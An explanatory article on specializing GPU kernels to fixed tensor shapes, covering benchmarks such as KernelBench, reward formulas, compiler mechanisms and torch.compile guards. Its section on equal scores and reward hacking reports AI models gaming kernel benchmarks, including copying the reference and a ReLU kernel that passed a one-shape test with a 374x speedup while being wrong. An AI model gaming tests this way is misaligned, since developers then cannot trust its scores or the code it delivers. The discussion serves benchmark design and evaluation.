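# Specializing optimized code to fixed input shapes and sizes

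## What does it mean to specialize code to fixed shapes?

Shape specialization means writing, compiling or tuning a program for inputs of particular dimensions. It is routine in software for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning, because code built for one known size often runs faster than code that has to handle any size.

The practice became contentious once developers began training AI systems to write GPU code and rewarding them for measured speed. If developers measure speed at only one input size, a system can write that size into its program. The result is sometimes an ordinary optimization and sometimes a program that works only on the test, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

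### Kernels, tensors and shapes

A *kernel* is a small program that runs one operation, or several fused operations, on a GPU. According to *Racer* (2026), a study of kernel bugs, a few dozen operations account for nearly all of the computation in a large language model, so a faster kernel for any one of them can save time repeatedly. Kernels work on *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. A tensor's *shape* is the list of the sizes of its dimensions.

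A tensor of shape 32 by 4096 holds 32 rows of 4096 numbers. A row sum adds up each row, so here it returns 32 numbers. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, a row sum takes one line of code that works for any number of rows and columns. That line can serve as the *reference*, the trusted, usually slower implementation against which people judge a new kernel.

A GPU has an array of processors, and NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide* explains that GPU programs divide their work into independent blocks of threads. For the row sum, a natural division is one block per row. With 256 threads in a block, each thread adds 16 of the 4096 numbers, and the block then combines the 256 partial sums. A different number of threads may be faster on another GPU or for longer rows, and much of tuning consists of choices like this.

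GPU memory is a single long line of cells, and the rows of a tensor normally lie in it end to end, so a kernel has to calculate where each row begins. In the example, row *r* begins at cell *r* × 4096 (counting from zero). The kernel can get the number 4096 from the tensor it receives, or the programmer can write it into the kernel's source code as a constant, which is called *hardcoding*.

### How a speedup reward is computed

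A *speedup reward* is a score that increases with the ratio of the reference program's running time to the kernel's. To compute it, an automatic grader compiles the kernel, runs both programs on the same random inputs, compares their outputs and times them. A kernel that fails to compile or gives a wrong output gets no reward.

The usual example is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 250 problems written in PyTorch: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete network architectures. Each problem is a short file that contains a reference implementation and a function that generates random inputs of fixed shapes. One matrix-multiplication problem, for example, sets M = 256, N = 256 and K = 131072, and every test of that problem uses those dimensions. The prompt includes the file, so the model is given these dimensions before it writes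 the kernel.

The KernelBench grader compares outputs on five random inputs. It then times each program over 100 runs, after three warm-up runs, and uses the mean. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the kernel takes 1, the speedup is 2. Ouyang and colleagues also tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs and got the same verdicts. The 50 kernels that passed on all five inputs passed on all hundred, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time. This is decent evidence that a handful of random values is enough at a given shape, but all hundred inputs had the same shape, so it isn't evidence about other shapes.

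The benchmark's developers chose this narrow scope because they wanted to produce specialized kernels quickly and cheaply. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* announcement defines correctness over a predefined set of shapes, with a tolerance of 0.01 for numerical differences. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) lists other benchmarks and training collections that test correctness on a few random inputs at a single fixed shape.

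Training an AI system requires turning these measurements into one number per kernel. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model on 180 of the KernelBench problems with the score

S = 0.3 · correct + (T_reference / T_kernel) · correct

where *correct* is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. A correct kernel that runs twice as fast as the reference earns 2.3, one that only keeps pace with it earns 1.3, and a wrong one earns 0 however fast it is. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used a reward that levels off. For a correct kernel they add 1 to the speedup, subtract 1.8 and pass the result through the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Matching the baseline then earns about 0.55, doubling its speed earns about 0.77, and further gains bring less and less. Neither formula has a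 term for how many shapes the kernel can handle.

### Four programs for the same sum

People use "specialized" or "hardcoded" kernels to mean at least four different kinds of program, often without distinguishing them. The row sum is simple enough to show all four. In the pseudocode below, `memory` stands for the cells that hold the tensor.

A *tuned general kernel* reads the dimensions from its input and is correct at every shape. Only its settings reflect a favourite size.

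```
tuned_sum(x):
    rows, cols = x.shape
    for r in 0 .. rows-1, in parallel, 256 threads each:  # 256 was fastest at 4096 columns
        out[r] = memory[r*cols] + ... + memory[r*cols + cols-1]
```

The sample answer that Ouyang and colleagues print for their matrix-multiplication problem takes the dimensions M, N and K from the tensors it receives, even though the problem file already gives all three.

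An *unchecked kernel* has the dimensions in its source and never compares them with the input.

```
fixed_sum(x):
    for r in 0 .. 31, in parallel, 256 threads each:
        out[r] = memory[r*4096] + ... + memory[r*4096 + 4095]
```

At 32 by 4096 this is correct. If the input is 32 by 8192, the program still starts a new row every 4096 cells, so its first output is the sum of the first half of row 0 and its second is the sum of the second half. It fills all 32 outputs from the first 16 rows and never reads the rest. The result has the right shape and plausible values, and no error appears. With narrower rows, the program would read past the end of the tensor, which might crash it or add whatever is in neighbouring memory to the sums.

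One added line turns this into a *strict kernel*, which stops with an error at any other shape.

```
strict_sum(x):
    if x.shape != (32, 4096): stop with an error
    return fixed_sum(x)
```

A *guarded kernel* makes the same comparison but runs correct general code if the input doesn't match. The comparison is called the *guard*, and the general code is called the *fallback*.

```
guarded_sum(x):
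    if x.shape == (32, 4096): return fixed_sum(x)
    return tuned_sum(x)
```

AI systems already produce such code. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) prints a matrix multiplication written by GPT-5 that raises an error unless one matrix is 4096 by 4096 and the other has 4096 columns. It also prints an attention kernel written by OpenAI's o3 model. Attention is the operation by which a language model relates each piece of text to earlier ones, and it runs in parallel copies called heads. The o3 kernel is written for 32 heads of 128 numbers each and does not check that the input matches. Given queries with 64 heads, it would step through memory at the wrong stride and return results for only 32. However, the task descriptions fixed these numbers, and both kernels passed every test that Xing and colleagues ran. The project's tool for inserting generated kernels into a running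 system keeps the original function as a fallback for when it has no suitable replacement.

A kernel can have a silent shape error without hardcoding a size. If it processes a row in chunks and the row length is not a multiple of the chunk size, the last chunk extends past the end of the row, and the program has to mask off the excess. Without the mask, the kernel still works when the row length divides evenly. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) includes faults of this kind in a small test collection. One kernel there, for an operation called softmax that turns numbers into probabilities, passed a fixed-shape check and then failed 13 of 30 trials under broader testing. The collection is too small, and too deliberately stocked with buggy kernels, to show how common such faults are, but it does show that a one-shape test can miss them.

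### Equal scores and reward hacking

Suppose all four row sums run twice as fast as the reference at 32 by 4096. Each then earns 2.3 under the formula of Baronio and colleagues. If anything, the formula slightly discourages the safer versions, because a guard and a fallback take effort to write and add nothing to the score, and reading the dimensions at run time can slow the code somewhat.

The equality results from testing on only one shape, and other test designs exist. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of kernels for ordinary processors, shows the AI system letters instead of concrete dimensions, measures speed over a set of hidden sizes, and gives a score of zero if any correctness check fails. If that set contains more than one size, a kernel hardcoded to one of them, with no fallback, would be unlikely to score above zero.

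*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* release notes describe models finding edge cases that "technically satisfy the reward function while bypassing the real goal." *Dr. Kernel* (2026) gives a crude example, copying the reference. The copy passes every correctness check and runs at about the reference's speed, so it would score 1.3 under the formula above if nobody screened for it. Baronio and colleagues had to screen for it with strict rules about what a submission may contain.

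*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a larger speedup. The operation was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The test drew its inputs from the range between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the input has the test's shape and, if so, returns it unchanged. The kernel passed with a measured speedup of 374x. The shape check looks like a guard, but the kernel gives the wrong output for any tensor of that shape that contains a negative number. A real guard would test the assumption the shortcut depends on, which is that the input has no negative values.

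The unchecked row sum is harder to judge than the ReLU kernel, which few people would defend. The row sum does all of the work at the shape it was given, and KernelBench describes specialized kernels as the desired result. Zhang and colleagues also consider shape specialization a legitimate optimization, so they kept the shapes fixed in their stricter tests.

### Model dimensions and request dimensions

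It matters which dimension a program fixes. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden size. Suppose the hidden size is 4096 and the model is currently processing 32 tokens. The 4096 is a *model dimension*, which is set in the model's configuration and stays the same whenever that model runs. The 32 is a *request dimension*, which can change on the next call, when another user sends a message or a response finishes.

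Xing and colleagues make this distinction in their task format, which marks each dimension as constant or variable. One of their tasks comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model in which a small layer selects which of many sub-networks should process each token. The layer multiplies an M × 2048 matrix by a weight matrix to get 128 numbers per token. The 2048 and the 128 are constant, while M is variable and equals 6 in one sample call. The GPT-5 kernel from the same project also follows this distinction. It requires the 4096s and reads M from the input.

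Request dimensions vary much more for some operations than for others. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FastKernels*, ran 11 models on realistic workloads and recorded 12.4 million calls to their component operations. Removing duplicates left about 87,700 distinct cases. Half of the operations had at most seven cases each, while those whose shapes depend on the number of tokens per step had thousands. Hardcoding every dimension might be practical for an operation with seven cases, but with thousands it would mean writing a separate kernel for each case or accepting one that almost never applies.

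Which sizes stay fixed depends on how the code is used. A vision system that always handles one image at a time has a constant batch size, and a library that serves hundreds of models has to treat the hidden size as variable. A KernelBench problem file lists M, N and K as plain numbers, with no indication of which would change in use, so a model that hardcodes all three does not violate its instructions.

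When a 33rd token arrives in a running language model, the four row-sum kernels behave differently. The tuned general kernel and the guarded kernel both return 33 correct sums, though the guarded kernel runs at the speed of its fallback. The strict kernel stops the request with an error, and an engineer will find the cause quickly. The unchecked kernel returns 32 sums and drops the last token without warning. A test at 32 by 4096 gave all four kernels the same reward, which would be right for a deployment that only ever needs that shape. The question is how a test should account for the other shapes a deployment needs, so that a kernel's score reflects its value in use.

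## Why does fixing the dimensions make a kernel faster?

Fixing a dimension can speed up a kernel in two ways. If the source code contains the number 4096, the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) can do some of the arithmetic in advance and leave out code for cases that can't occur. A programmer who knows that rows will have 4096 columns can also choose settings that suit that length without writing 4096 into the code, as in the tuned general row sum, which uses 256 threads per block.

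*DLCB* (Collins, Brandon and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much the compiler contributes. DLCB is a compiler built at NVIDIA that can compile the same model with every dimension fixed or every dimension open. Over a set of image-recognition models on an H100 GPU, the fixed versions ran at 1.10 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch and the open versions at 0.92 times, a difference of about 20%. Part of that difference comes from memory layout rather than from constants inside kernels. With every dimension open, the compiler could not determine the order in which an image tensor was stored, so it could not switch to the order in which convolutions run faster. The open versions also left model dimensions open, and Collins and colleagues expect that fixing those would recover some of the loss.

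### Unrolled loops and registers

Besides doing its actual work, a loop has to increase a counter, compare it with a limit and jump back to the start on each pass. If the limit is a constant, the compiler can write out all the passes one after another and leave out these extra instructions. This is called *full unrolling*. NVIDIA's *GPU Pro Tip* shows a loop that adds up an array of five numbers being reduced to only four addition instructions. In the row sum, where 256 threads share 4096 columns, each thread's loop would become 16 loads and 15 additions.

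If the row length is known only at run time, the compiler can still unroll the loop in groups of, say, four passes, with extra code for the remainder. So full unrolling matters most for short loops, where loop overhead is a large share of the work. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepGEMM*, a matrix-multiplication library from the AI company DeepSeek, call full unrolling very important for small shapes. Their library ran 1.4 to 2.7 times as fast as DeepSeek's earlier implementation when one matrix had 64 rows, but only 1.0 to 1.2 times as fast when it had 4096. These results fit that claim, although the two implementations differ in many other ways.

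Unrolling also affects where a thread keeps its numbers. The fastest storage on a GPU is the *register*, from which arithmetic instructions take their inputs directly. The compiler must choose each instruction's registers in advance, so it can keep an array in registers only if it can determine which element each instruction uses. This requires a constant array size and, usually, an unrolled loop. Otherwise the compiler puts the array in what CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, calls local memory. Despite its name, local memory is off the chip, and an access that misses the caches takes hundreds of clock cycles, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide*.

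The row sum uses each number once, so it gains little here. Softmax gains more because it finds the largest number in a row, then sums the exponentials, then divides each exponential by that sum. With 4096 columns and 256 threads, each thread can read its 16 numbers once and keep them in registers for all three steps. A kernel that accepts any row length can't set aside a fixed number of registers for the whole row, so it typically reads the row again.

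This works only up to a point. NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming and Optimization* (2024) lists about 65,000 registers for each of the H200's 132 processors, and all the threads on a processor share them. At 32 registers per thread, a processor has room for 2048 threads, and at 64 it has room for only 1024. A GPU switches to other threads while some wait for memory, so a kernel that uses too many registers per thread can end up slower. A row of 65,536 columns would give each of the 256 threads 256 numbers to hold, more than fit in the registers a single thread may have, and the compiler would have to *spill* some of them to local memory. Even then the slowdown may be small, because the caches also hold local memory and a kernel with enough arithmetic can hide the delay.

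### Wide loads and cheaper index arithmetic

A thread can load one 4-byte number per instruction, or four if they are adjacent in memory. In the copying example of NVIDIA's *CUDA Pro Tip*, the four-number version needs a quarter as many loads and stores. However, the address of a 16-byte load must be a multiple of 16. With 4096 columns, every row begins at such an address, but with 4098 columns, the second row begins at byte 16,392, which is not a multiple of 16. A 16-byte load there crashes the kernel, according to course material from Aalto University. A row length that isn't a multiple of four also leaves one to three numbers over, which need separate code.

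Processing several numbers at once only requires the row length to be divisible by four. The open-dimension kernels that Collins and colleagues generate check this at run time, then choose between a wide version and a version that processes one number at a time. But each kernel checks for only one width, and the image models needed several, so the wide version often didn't run. Collins and colleagues put the resulting slowdown at 20 to 25% for a typical kernel.

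Fixing the dimensions speeds up index arithmetic. Suppose a kernel numbers the cells of a tensor from zero and gives each thread one position *i*. The thread divides *i* by the number of columns; the quotient is its row and the remainder is its column. Integer division is slow on a GPU, taking up to 20 instructions according to NVIDIA. If the number of columns is fixed at 4096, which is 2 to the power of 12, the compiler can replace the division with a shift by 12 bits and get the remainder by keeping the last 12 bits. For constants that aren't powers of two, compilers usually replace the division with a multiplication and a shift.

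A kernel with open dimensions can also use this last trick. DLCB calculates the multiplier and the shift on the main processor before each launch and passes them to the kernel. Collins and colleagues still list address calculations among the reasons their open kernels are slower, because the compiler can't simplify expressions whose values it doesn't know. How much this matters depends on the operation. The row sum, with one block per row, needs no division, while a kernel that reshapes a tensor may need several divisions per element.

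### Fixed shared-memory sizes

The threads of a block exchange partial results through *shared memory*, a small, fast memory on each processor. On the H200, shared memory and a cache together occupy 256 KiB per processor, according to NVIDIA. If a programmer declares a shared array with a constant size, the compiler can work out the addresses and the amount of memory in advance. A general kernel can still use shared memory, because the calling program can set the size at launch, but the compiler misses some chances to simplify the code and the program must do a short calculation before each launch.

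The size of the array can determine which algorithm is possible. Suppose a softmax kernel keeps a whole row of 4-byte numbers in shared memory. At 4096 columns, the row takes 16 KiB. At 131,072 columns, it would take 512 KiB, twice the shared memory the processor has, and the launch would fail. Changing the size constant in the kernel wouldn't help, because a row that long needs a kernel that processes it in pieces.

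Zhang and colleagues defend shape specialization as a legitimate optimization, giving as examples loop bounds fixed at compile time, fixed shared-memory sizes and aligned wide loads.

### Dropping the mask on the last block

A kernel that processes an array of 1000 numbers in blocks of 256 threads, with one number per thread, needs four blocks. The first three cover 768 numbers, leaving 232 for the fourth. The fourth block's other 24 threads would read and write past the end of the array, so every thread first compares its position with 1000 and does nothing if it is too high. The programmer can leave out this comparison, called the *mask*, if the array always has 1024 numbers, because all four blocks are then full.

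Fixing the length at 1000 helps less. The programmer could launch four blocks of 250 threads and omit the mask, but the hardware runs threads in groups of 32. Each block would fill seven groups and leave six places empty in the eighth. The four blocks would leave 24 places idle, the same number as before, so the only saving is the comparison.

A mask on its own usually adds little time. When the condition is short, the GPU doesn't have to jump to different code. All the threads run the same instructions, and those that fail the test don't read or write anything. Checks inside a hot loop can slow a kernel considerably more. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) reports that safety checks slowed two kernels by 17 to 22% when the compiler left them next to each memory access. Those checks tested whether the index of a whole block of data was in range, so the figure is at best a loose guide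 to how much masks slow a kernel.

### A worked example of tile size

The choice of settings can affect speed as much as anything the compiler does. A GPU multiplies large matrices by cutting the output into rectangles called *tiles* and assigning each tile to a block of threads. Suppose a GPU has 132 processors, like the H200, and each processor handles one tile at a time, taking one unit of time for a tile of 128 by 128 numbers.

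A 1536 by 1536 output contains 12 × 12 = 144 tiles of 128 by 128. The 132 processors compute the first 132 tiles at the same time, and the remaining 12 tiles need a second round that leaves 120 processors idle. The total time is 2.0, counting each round as 1.0.

Tiles of 128 by 192 hold 1.5 times as many numbers, so we can assume each takes 1.5 times as long. The output now contains 12 × 8 = 96 tiles, which all fit into one round. The total time is 1.5 instead of 2.0, so the larger tile is 2.0 / 1.5 = 1.33 times faster, even though 36 processors are idle throughout.

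Now take 128 rows away. An output of 1408 by 1536 contains 11 × 12 = 132 of the square tiles, exactly one full round, and the time drops to 1.0. The larger tiles number 88 and still take 1.5, so the square tile is now 1.5 times faster. The same calculation for some larger outputs gives:

| Output | 128 × 128 tiles | Time | 128 × 192 tiles | Time | Faster choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1408 × 1536 | 132, 1 round | 1.0 | 88, 1 round | 1.5 | 128 × 128, by 1.50x |
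| 1536 × 1536 | 144, 2 rounds | 2.0 | 96, 1 round | 1.5 | 128 × 192, by 1.33x |
| 3072 × 3072 | 576, 5 rounds | 5.0 | 384, 3 rounds | 4.5 | 128 × 192, by 1.11x |
| 4096 × 4096 | 1024, 8 rounds | 8.0 | 704, 6 rounds | 9.0 | 128 × 128, by 1.13x |
| 8192 × 8192 | 4096, 32 rounds | 32.0 | 2752, 21 rounds | 31.5 | 128 × 192, by 1.02x |

The faster tile size alternates, but the difference in speed shrinks as the number of rounds grows, because one partly empty round matters less among thirty than among two. At 4096 columns, the larger tile also wastes time because 4096 isn't a multiple of 192, so the last tile in each row of tiles is two-thirds empty but takes as long as a full one.

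This simplifies real hardware. A larger tile reuses each number it loads more often, so 1.5 somewhat overstates its running time, and a processor can sometimes run two small tiles at once. But the jumps in running time do occur. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes a measurement on an A100, which has 108 processors, with tiles of 256 by 128. An output of 2304 by 1536 makes exactly 108 tiles. Adding eight columns makes 117, and the running time roughly doubles.

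*DeepGEMM* gives a practical example for a GPU with 132 processors. Dividing a 256 by 7168 output into 128 by 128 tiles uses only 112 of them. Reducing the tile width to 112 uses 128 processors and gives each one an eighth less work. Few programmers would choose 112 without knowing the shape, since tile widths are typically powers of two.

### Which gains need a constant in the code?

A tile size is usually a constant in the compiled code too, but it isn't a dimension of the input. A kernel with tiles of 128 by 192 can read M, N and K from its tensors, mask the edges and return a correct product at any size. At an unlucky size it is merely slow. The same goes for the number of threads per block. The other mechanisms depend on the input's dimensions to varying degrees:

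| Mechanism | What must be constant or known | What a kernel for all shapes can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | The number of passes | Unroll in groups, with code for the remainder |
| Arrays in registers | The array's size and the indices | Hold pieces of a fixed size |
| Cheap division | The divisor | Use a multiplier computed before launch |
| Fixed shared memory | The array's size | Set the size at launch |
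| Wide loads | That addresses align and rows divide evenly | Check at run time and keep a slower version |
| No mask | That blocks divide the length evenly | Check at run time and keep a masked version |
| Tile size, threads per block | Nothing about the input | Use any setting, with masks at the edges |

Even a gain that requires a constant doesn't require a programmer to write 4096 into the source by hand. The source can leave the dimension as a parameter that the compiler fills in:

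```
sum<COLS>(x):
    rows = x.shape[0]
    for r in 0 .. rows-1, in parallel, 256 threads each:
        out[r] = memory[r*COLS] + ... + memory[r*COLS + COLS-1]

compile sum<4096>     # the compiler treats COLS as the number 4096
compile sum<8192>     # a second program from the same source
```

Each compiled program is as specialized as the hardcoded one, but the same source works for every row length it is compiled for. CUDA supports this through C++ templates, which NVIDIA mentions as a way to supply the constant size an array needs to be kept in registers. *DeepGEMM* goes further and compiles its kernels while the application is running, with the matrix dimensions as constants. This approach adds compilation time and requires a separate program for each shape. Like the unchecked row sum, `sum<4096>` gives wrong results on rows of length 8192, so something has to match each input to the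 right program.

In the example above, the row length is a model dimension and is compiled in, while the number of rows is a request dimension and is read from the tensor at run time. Leaving the number of rows unfixed slows the kernel very little, because it determines only how many blocks run, and almost everything a compiler can simplify in this kernel depends on the row length.

### Do language models use the shapes they are given?

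An AI system that receives fixed dimensions in its prompt could use any of these mechanisms. In *Prior Knowledge or Search*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, do so. The tests covered three operations (softmax, a matrix multiplication with one input transposed, and a convolution fused with several later steps), each at ten input sizes from small to large. The models wrote 20 CUDA kernels for each size at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Every prompt contained a reference implementation with the concrete sizes. Half of the prompt conditions also ended with an instruction to optimize mainly for those sizes.

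The extra instruction made no visible difference. The share of correct kernels stayed nearly flat from the smallest inputs to the largest, but the kernels were written separately for each size, so this isn't evidence that any single kernel would work at all ten sizes. The settings the models chose also changed little with input size. For matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78% of the kernels. Individual settings were less concentrated, with each of the three tile dimensions fixed at 32 in about a quarter of the matrix-multiplication kernels. A block size of 256 threads appeared in 36 to 44% of the softmax kernels, depending on temperature, and in about 80% of the fused convolutions.

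Repeating one setting mainly slows softmax and matrix multiplication at larger sizes. Redko and colleagues tested this by keeping each kernel's algorithm the same and trying other thread counts and tile sizes by hand. A softmax over 1024 rows of 16,384 numbers took 0.167 milliseconds with the usual 256 threads, 1.76 times as long as the 0.095 milliseconds it took with 1024 threads. For a product of two 4096 by 4096 matrices, tiles of 32 took 1.67 times as long as tiles of 64. The usual choice slowed kernels by at most 3% on the smallest inputs and on the fused convolution, the operation for which the models repeated settings most.

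None of these losses comes from failing to hardcode the dimensions. The softmax kernel can still read its row length from the input and get a 1.76x speedup at this size from a better thread count.

The models in that experiment got no feedback on how fast their kernels ran, so Redko and colleagues ran a second experiment that provided it. They took finished kernels for nine matrix multiplications and nine softmax workloads and had gpt-oss-120b improve only the settings. The model had 50 attempts per workload and was given the results of earlier attempts. Optuna's TPE method, a conventional search program, had the same allowed settings and number of attempts. TPE builds a statistical model of which settings have run fast so far and uses it to sample new ones. It found the faster configuration on 14 of the 18 workloads. On average, the language model's best matrix-multiplication kernels took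 1.62 milliseconds and TPE's took 1.49. For softmax, the averages were 0.032 and 0.026 milliseconds.

The language model had searched a narrow range. For softmax, 84% of its proposed thread counts fell into the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% for TPE. The gap reflects a poor search over numbers and can't be due to programming errors, since the kernel code was the same for both. Autotuning systems already search over numbers routinely.

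Redko and colleagues also compared three language models with MetaSchedule, the TVM compiler's search tool. At KernelBench's original sizes, the two approaches were roughly even. When the inputs were smaller, for example a 128 by 512 matrix instead of a 2048 by 8192 one, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65 to 71% of cases. The language models had to write in TVM's own intermediate language, which they handle less reliably than CUDA, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary GPU code. But they used the same language at both sizes, so it is less likely to explain why the results changed with size.

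These results cover only a few open-weight models, and the main experiment covers only two, neither close to the strongest systems of late 2026. They also don't show that models ignore dimensions altogether. The GPT-5 matrix multiplication that Xing and colleagues printed contains the 4096s from its task. Redko and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning on kernel writing as one remedy for the habit they found. If the reward measures speed at a single shape, such training also encourages a model to use the dimensions in its prompt.

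## How do compilers specialize to one shape and still handle the next?

A program compiled for rows of 4096 numbers, such as `sum<4096>`, is safe only if something checks the row length before running it. PyTorch's torch.compile adds such checks automatically. It compiles a function for the shapes of the first input and recompiles it if a later input has different shapes.

### Tracing and guards

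To use torch.compile, a programmer adds one line above a Python function. Compilation starts when the program first calls that function with real inputs. A component called Dynamo then steps through the function and records its tensor operations in order. PyTorch calls this *tracing* and the resulting list a *graph*. A second component turns the graph into kernels.

A graph has no branches, so it contains only the path taken during the call it was recorded from. PyTorch's *Dynamo Deep-Dive* shows a function that applies one formula if an argument *n* is at least 0 and another if it is negative. After a call with *n* = 2, the graph contains only the first formula, with *n* + 1 replaced by the constant 3. On the first call, Dynamo also treats tensor sizes as constants. If the function multiplies by the number of rows and the input has 8 rows, the graph multiplies by 8.

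Such a graph is valid only for some inputs, so Dynamo stores it with guards, which are conditions such as the input having 8 rows. Jain (2025) explains in *Inside torch.compile Guards* that PyTorch keeps a list of compiled versions for each function. On each call, it runs the first version in the list whose guards all pass. If there is none, it compiles a new version, up to a default limit of eight. After that, it runs the function as ordinary, uncompiled PyTorch whenever none of the eight fits. This resembles the guarded row sum, except that PyTorch's first fallback is to compile a new version.

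Guards cover much more than shapes. Jain compiled a small module that normalizes its input and adds two constants, and the guards checked the input's data type, the values of both constants and even a normalization setting that programmers rarely change. PyTorch checks these because, in Jain's view, a silent error from an outdated graph is far harder to diagnose than an extra recompilation.

However, guards cover only the assumptions that the compiler makes. Suppose the function calls a prewritten CUDA kernel that is hardcoded for 4096 columns. The compiler doesn't read the kernel's source. If the number of columns has varied and the compiler no longer fixes it, a tensor with 8192 columns can reach the kernel unchecked.

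### Four calls to one function

The function below adds up each row and multiplies the sums by the number of rows.

```
@torch.compile
def scaled_sum(x):                    # x has shape (batch, 4096)
    return x.sum(dim=1) * x.shape[0]
```

Suppose a program calls it with batch sizes 8, 8, 16 and 1.

| Batch size | What torch.compile does | Shape guard of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Compiles version A, with 8 and 4096 as constants | 8 rows, 4096 columns |
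| 8 | Reuses A | |
| 16 | Finds that A's guard fails, compiles version B for a variable number of rows | at least 2 rows, 4096 columns |
| 1 | Finds that both guards fail, compiles version C for one row | 1 row, 4096 columns |

On the third call, the compiler compares the new sizes with the earlier ones. Only the number of rows has changed, so it replaces that number with a symbol and keeps 4096 fixed. The guards that PyTorch prints in the *Deep-Dive* for inputs of 4 by 3 and then 8 by 3 follow this pattern, including the lower limit of 2. PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes* (2023, updated January 2026) calls this behaviour *automatic dynamic*, and PyTorch's *Dealing with Recompilations* (2025, updated July 2026) confirms that the default setting tries variable sizes only after the first compilation.

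A fifth call with 33 rows would reuse B. A call with 8 rows would satisfy both A and B, and PyTorch would run whichever came first in its list.

Automatic dynamic in effect identifies the request dimensions by treating every dimension as a model dimension until its size changes. This means that one compilation may soon be useless. An engineer who already knows that the batch size varies can mark that dimension in advance, with a minimum and maximum if known, and skip version A. PyTorch can also save these decisions to a file for use on other machines.

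One variable-size version isn't always enough, because the function may branch on size. *Dynamic Shapes* gives an example of a function that does one thing at size 10, another at other sizes up to 30 and a third above 30. Calling it with sizes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 produces three graphs, even with variable sizes switched on from the start.

### Why are sizes 0 and 1 special?

Version B would probably have worked for a batch of one, but its guard excludes that size. By default, torch.compile gives sizes 0 and 1 their own versions and assumes that every other variable size is at least 2.

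The compiler assumes that a variable size is at least 2 because many PyTorch operations behave differently at 0 and 1. A tensor with a dimension of size 0 is empty. A dimension of size 1 *broadcasts*, so if a program adds a 1 by 4096 tensor to a 16 by 4096 tensor, PyTorch repeats the single row 16 times. Adding a 2 by 4096 tensor instead would be an error. If a variable size could be 1, the compiler would have to allow for repetition in every addition. Size 1 also complicates the test for whether a tensor's numbers lie end to end in memory. Assuming a size of at least 2 settles these questions without further guards.

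This causes trouble for models whose sizes are often very small. PyTorch's *The Zero-One Specialization Problem* (2025) gives the example of hand tracking, where an image may contain no hands, one or two. Each such dimension has three cases (0, 1, and 2 or more), so a function with three independent dimensions could need 27 versions, far above the default limit of eight. *Guard-Free Dynamic Shapes* (Sakka, Hirsh and colleagues, 2025) names this as a source of many recompilations in models with lots of variable inputs. Running the general version at size 1 anyway often works, but PyTorch warns that it isn't guaranteed to be correct.

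Even a model with one variable dimension can be affected. A server that has only handled batches of 8 and 16 will have to compile when it receives a batch of 1.

### What do compiling and checking cost?

With nothing saved from earlier runs, compilation takes seconds to minutes for common models and up to a few hours for very large ones, according to PyTorch's *Reducing Compile Time* (2026). Each recompilation adds to this time. If a version takes 30 seconds to compile and saves 1 millisecond per call, it has to run 30,000 times before it saves as much time as it took to compile. Batch sizes that a server handles all day will easily reach that number, but rare ones may never reach it.

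In *BladeDISC* (2023), Zheng, Pan and colleagues ran ten inferences of the language model BERT-large in TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, varying the batch size and text length so that no shape repeated. With XLA, a compiler that built a new program for each shape, they took about 20 times as long as without it. This is a worst case, because ten calls are too few for almost any compiler to save as much time as compilation takes.

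Checking the guards takes time on every call. Jain measured 0.027 milliseconds for the small normalization module and about 0.9 milliseconds for an artificial model with nearly 500 tiny layers. By comparison, the well-tuned softmax that Redko and colleagues timed ran in 0.095 milliseconds. The checks run on the main processor, and the GPU may have to wait for them. They run once per call of the compiled function rather than once per kernel, so they would hardly matter in a model that takes 100 milliseconds but would in one that takes 2.

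PyTorch offers ways to skip some of the checks. One option, meant for use after a warm-up period, keeps only the guards needed to tell the existing versions apart, and it reduced Jain's 0.9 milliseconds to almost nothing. Another drops the guards on PyTorch's built-in layers, which left about 0.37 milliseconds. Both options have "unsafe" in their names because a change that the dropped guards would have caught can now silently produce wrong results.

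For a running service, the worst effect of recompilation is usually delay. A user who normally gets an answer in a fraction of a second might wait half a minute if their request triggers it. Edward Yang, a PyTorch developer who blogs as ezyang (2024), advises operators to warm up each new process with a representative set of inputs before sending it any traffic. This moves the delay to startup, where it still matters because operators start extra copies of a model when traffic is heaviest. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) analyzed request records from several production services and found peak rates of 2 to 20 times the average. In their tests, a language model with 3 billion parameters took 20 seconds to start on an H100. Saving compiled code between runs can shorten startup. The hosting company Replicate reports that doing so cut the startup time of one image model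 from about 120 seconds to 60.

### Assumptions inferred from an example

Version B's guard is predictable from `scaled_sum` and the rule about 0 and 1, but other guards are harder to predict. PyTorch's *Backed to Unbacked*, a post from January 2026, describes a function that takes path A if a size is below 1024 and path B otherwise. The compiler has to choose a path even when the size is variable, so it uses the size of the example input, which PyTorch calls a *hint*. If that size is 10, the graph contains path A and a guard requiring the size to be below 1024. If it were 2000, the same source code would produce path B and a guard requiring the size to be at least 1024.

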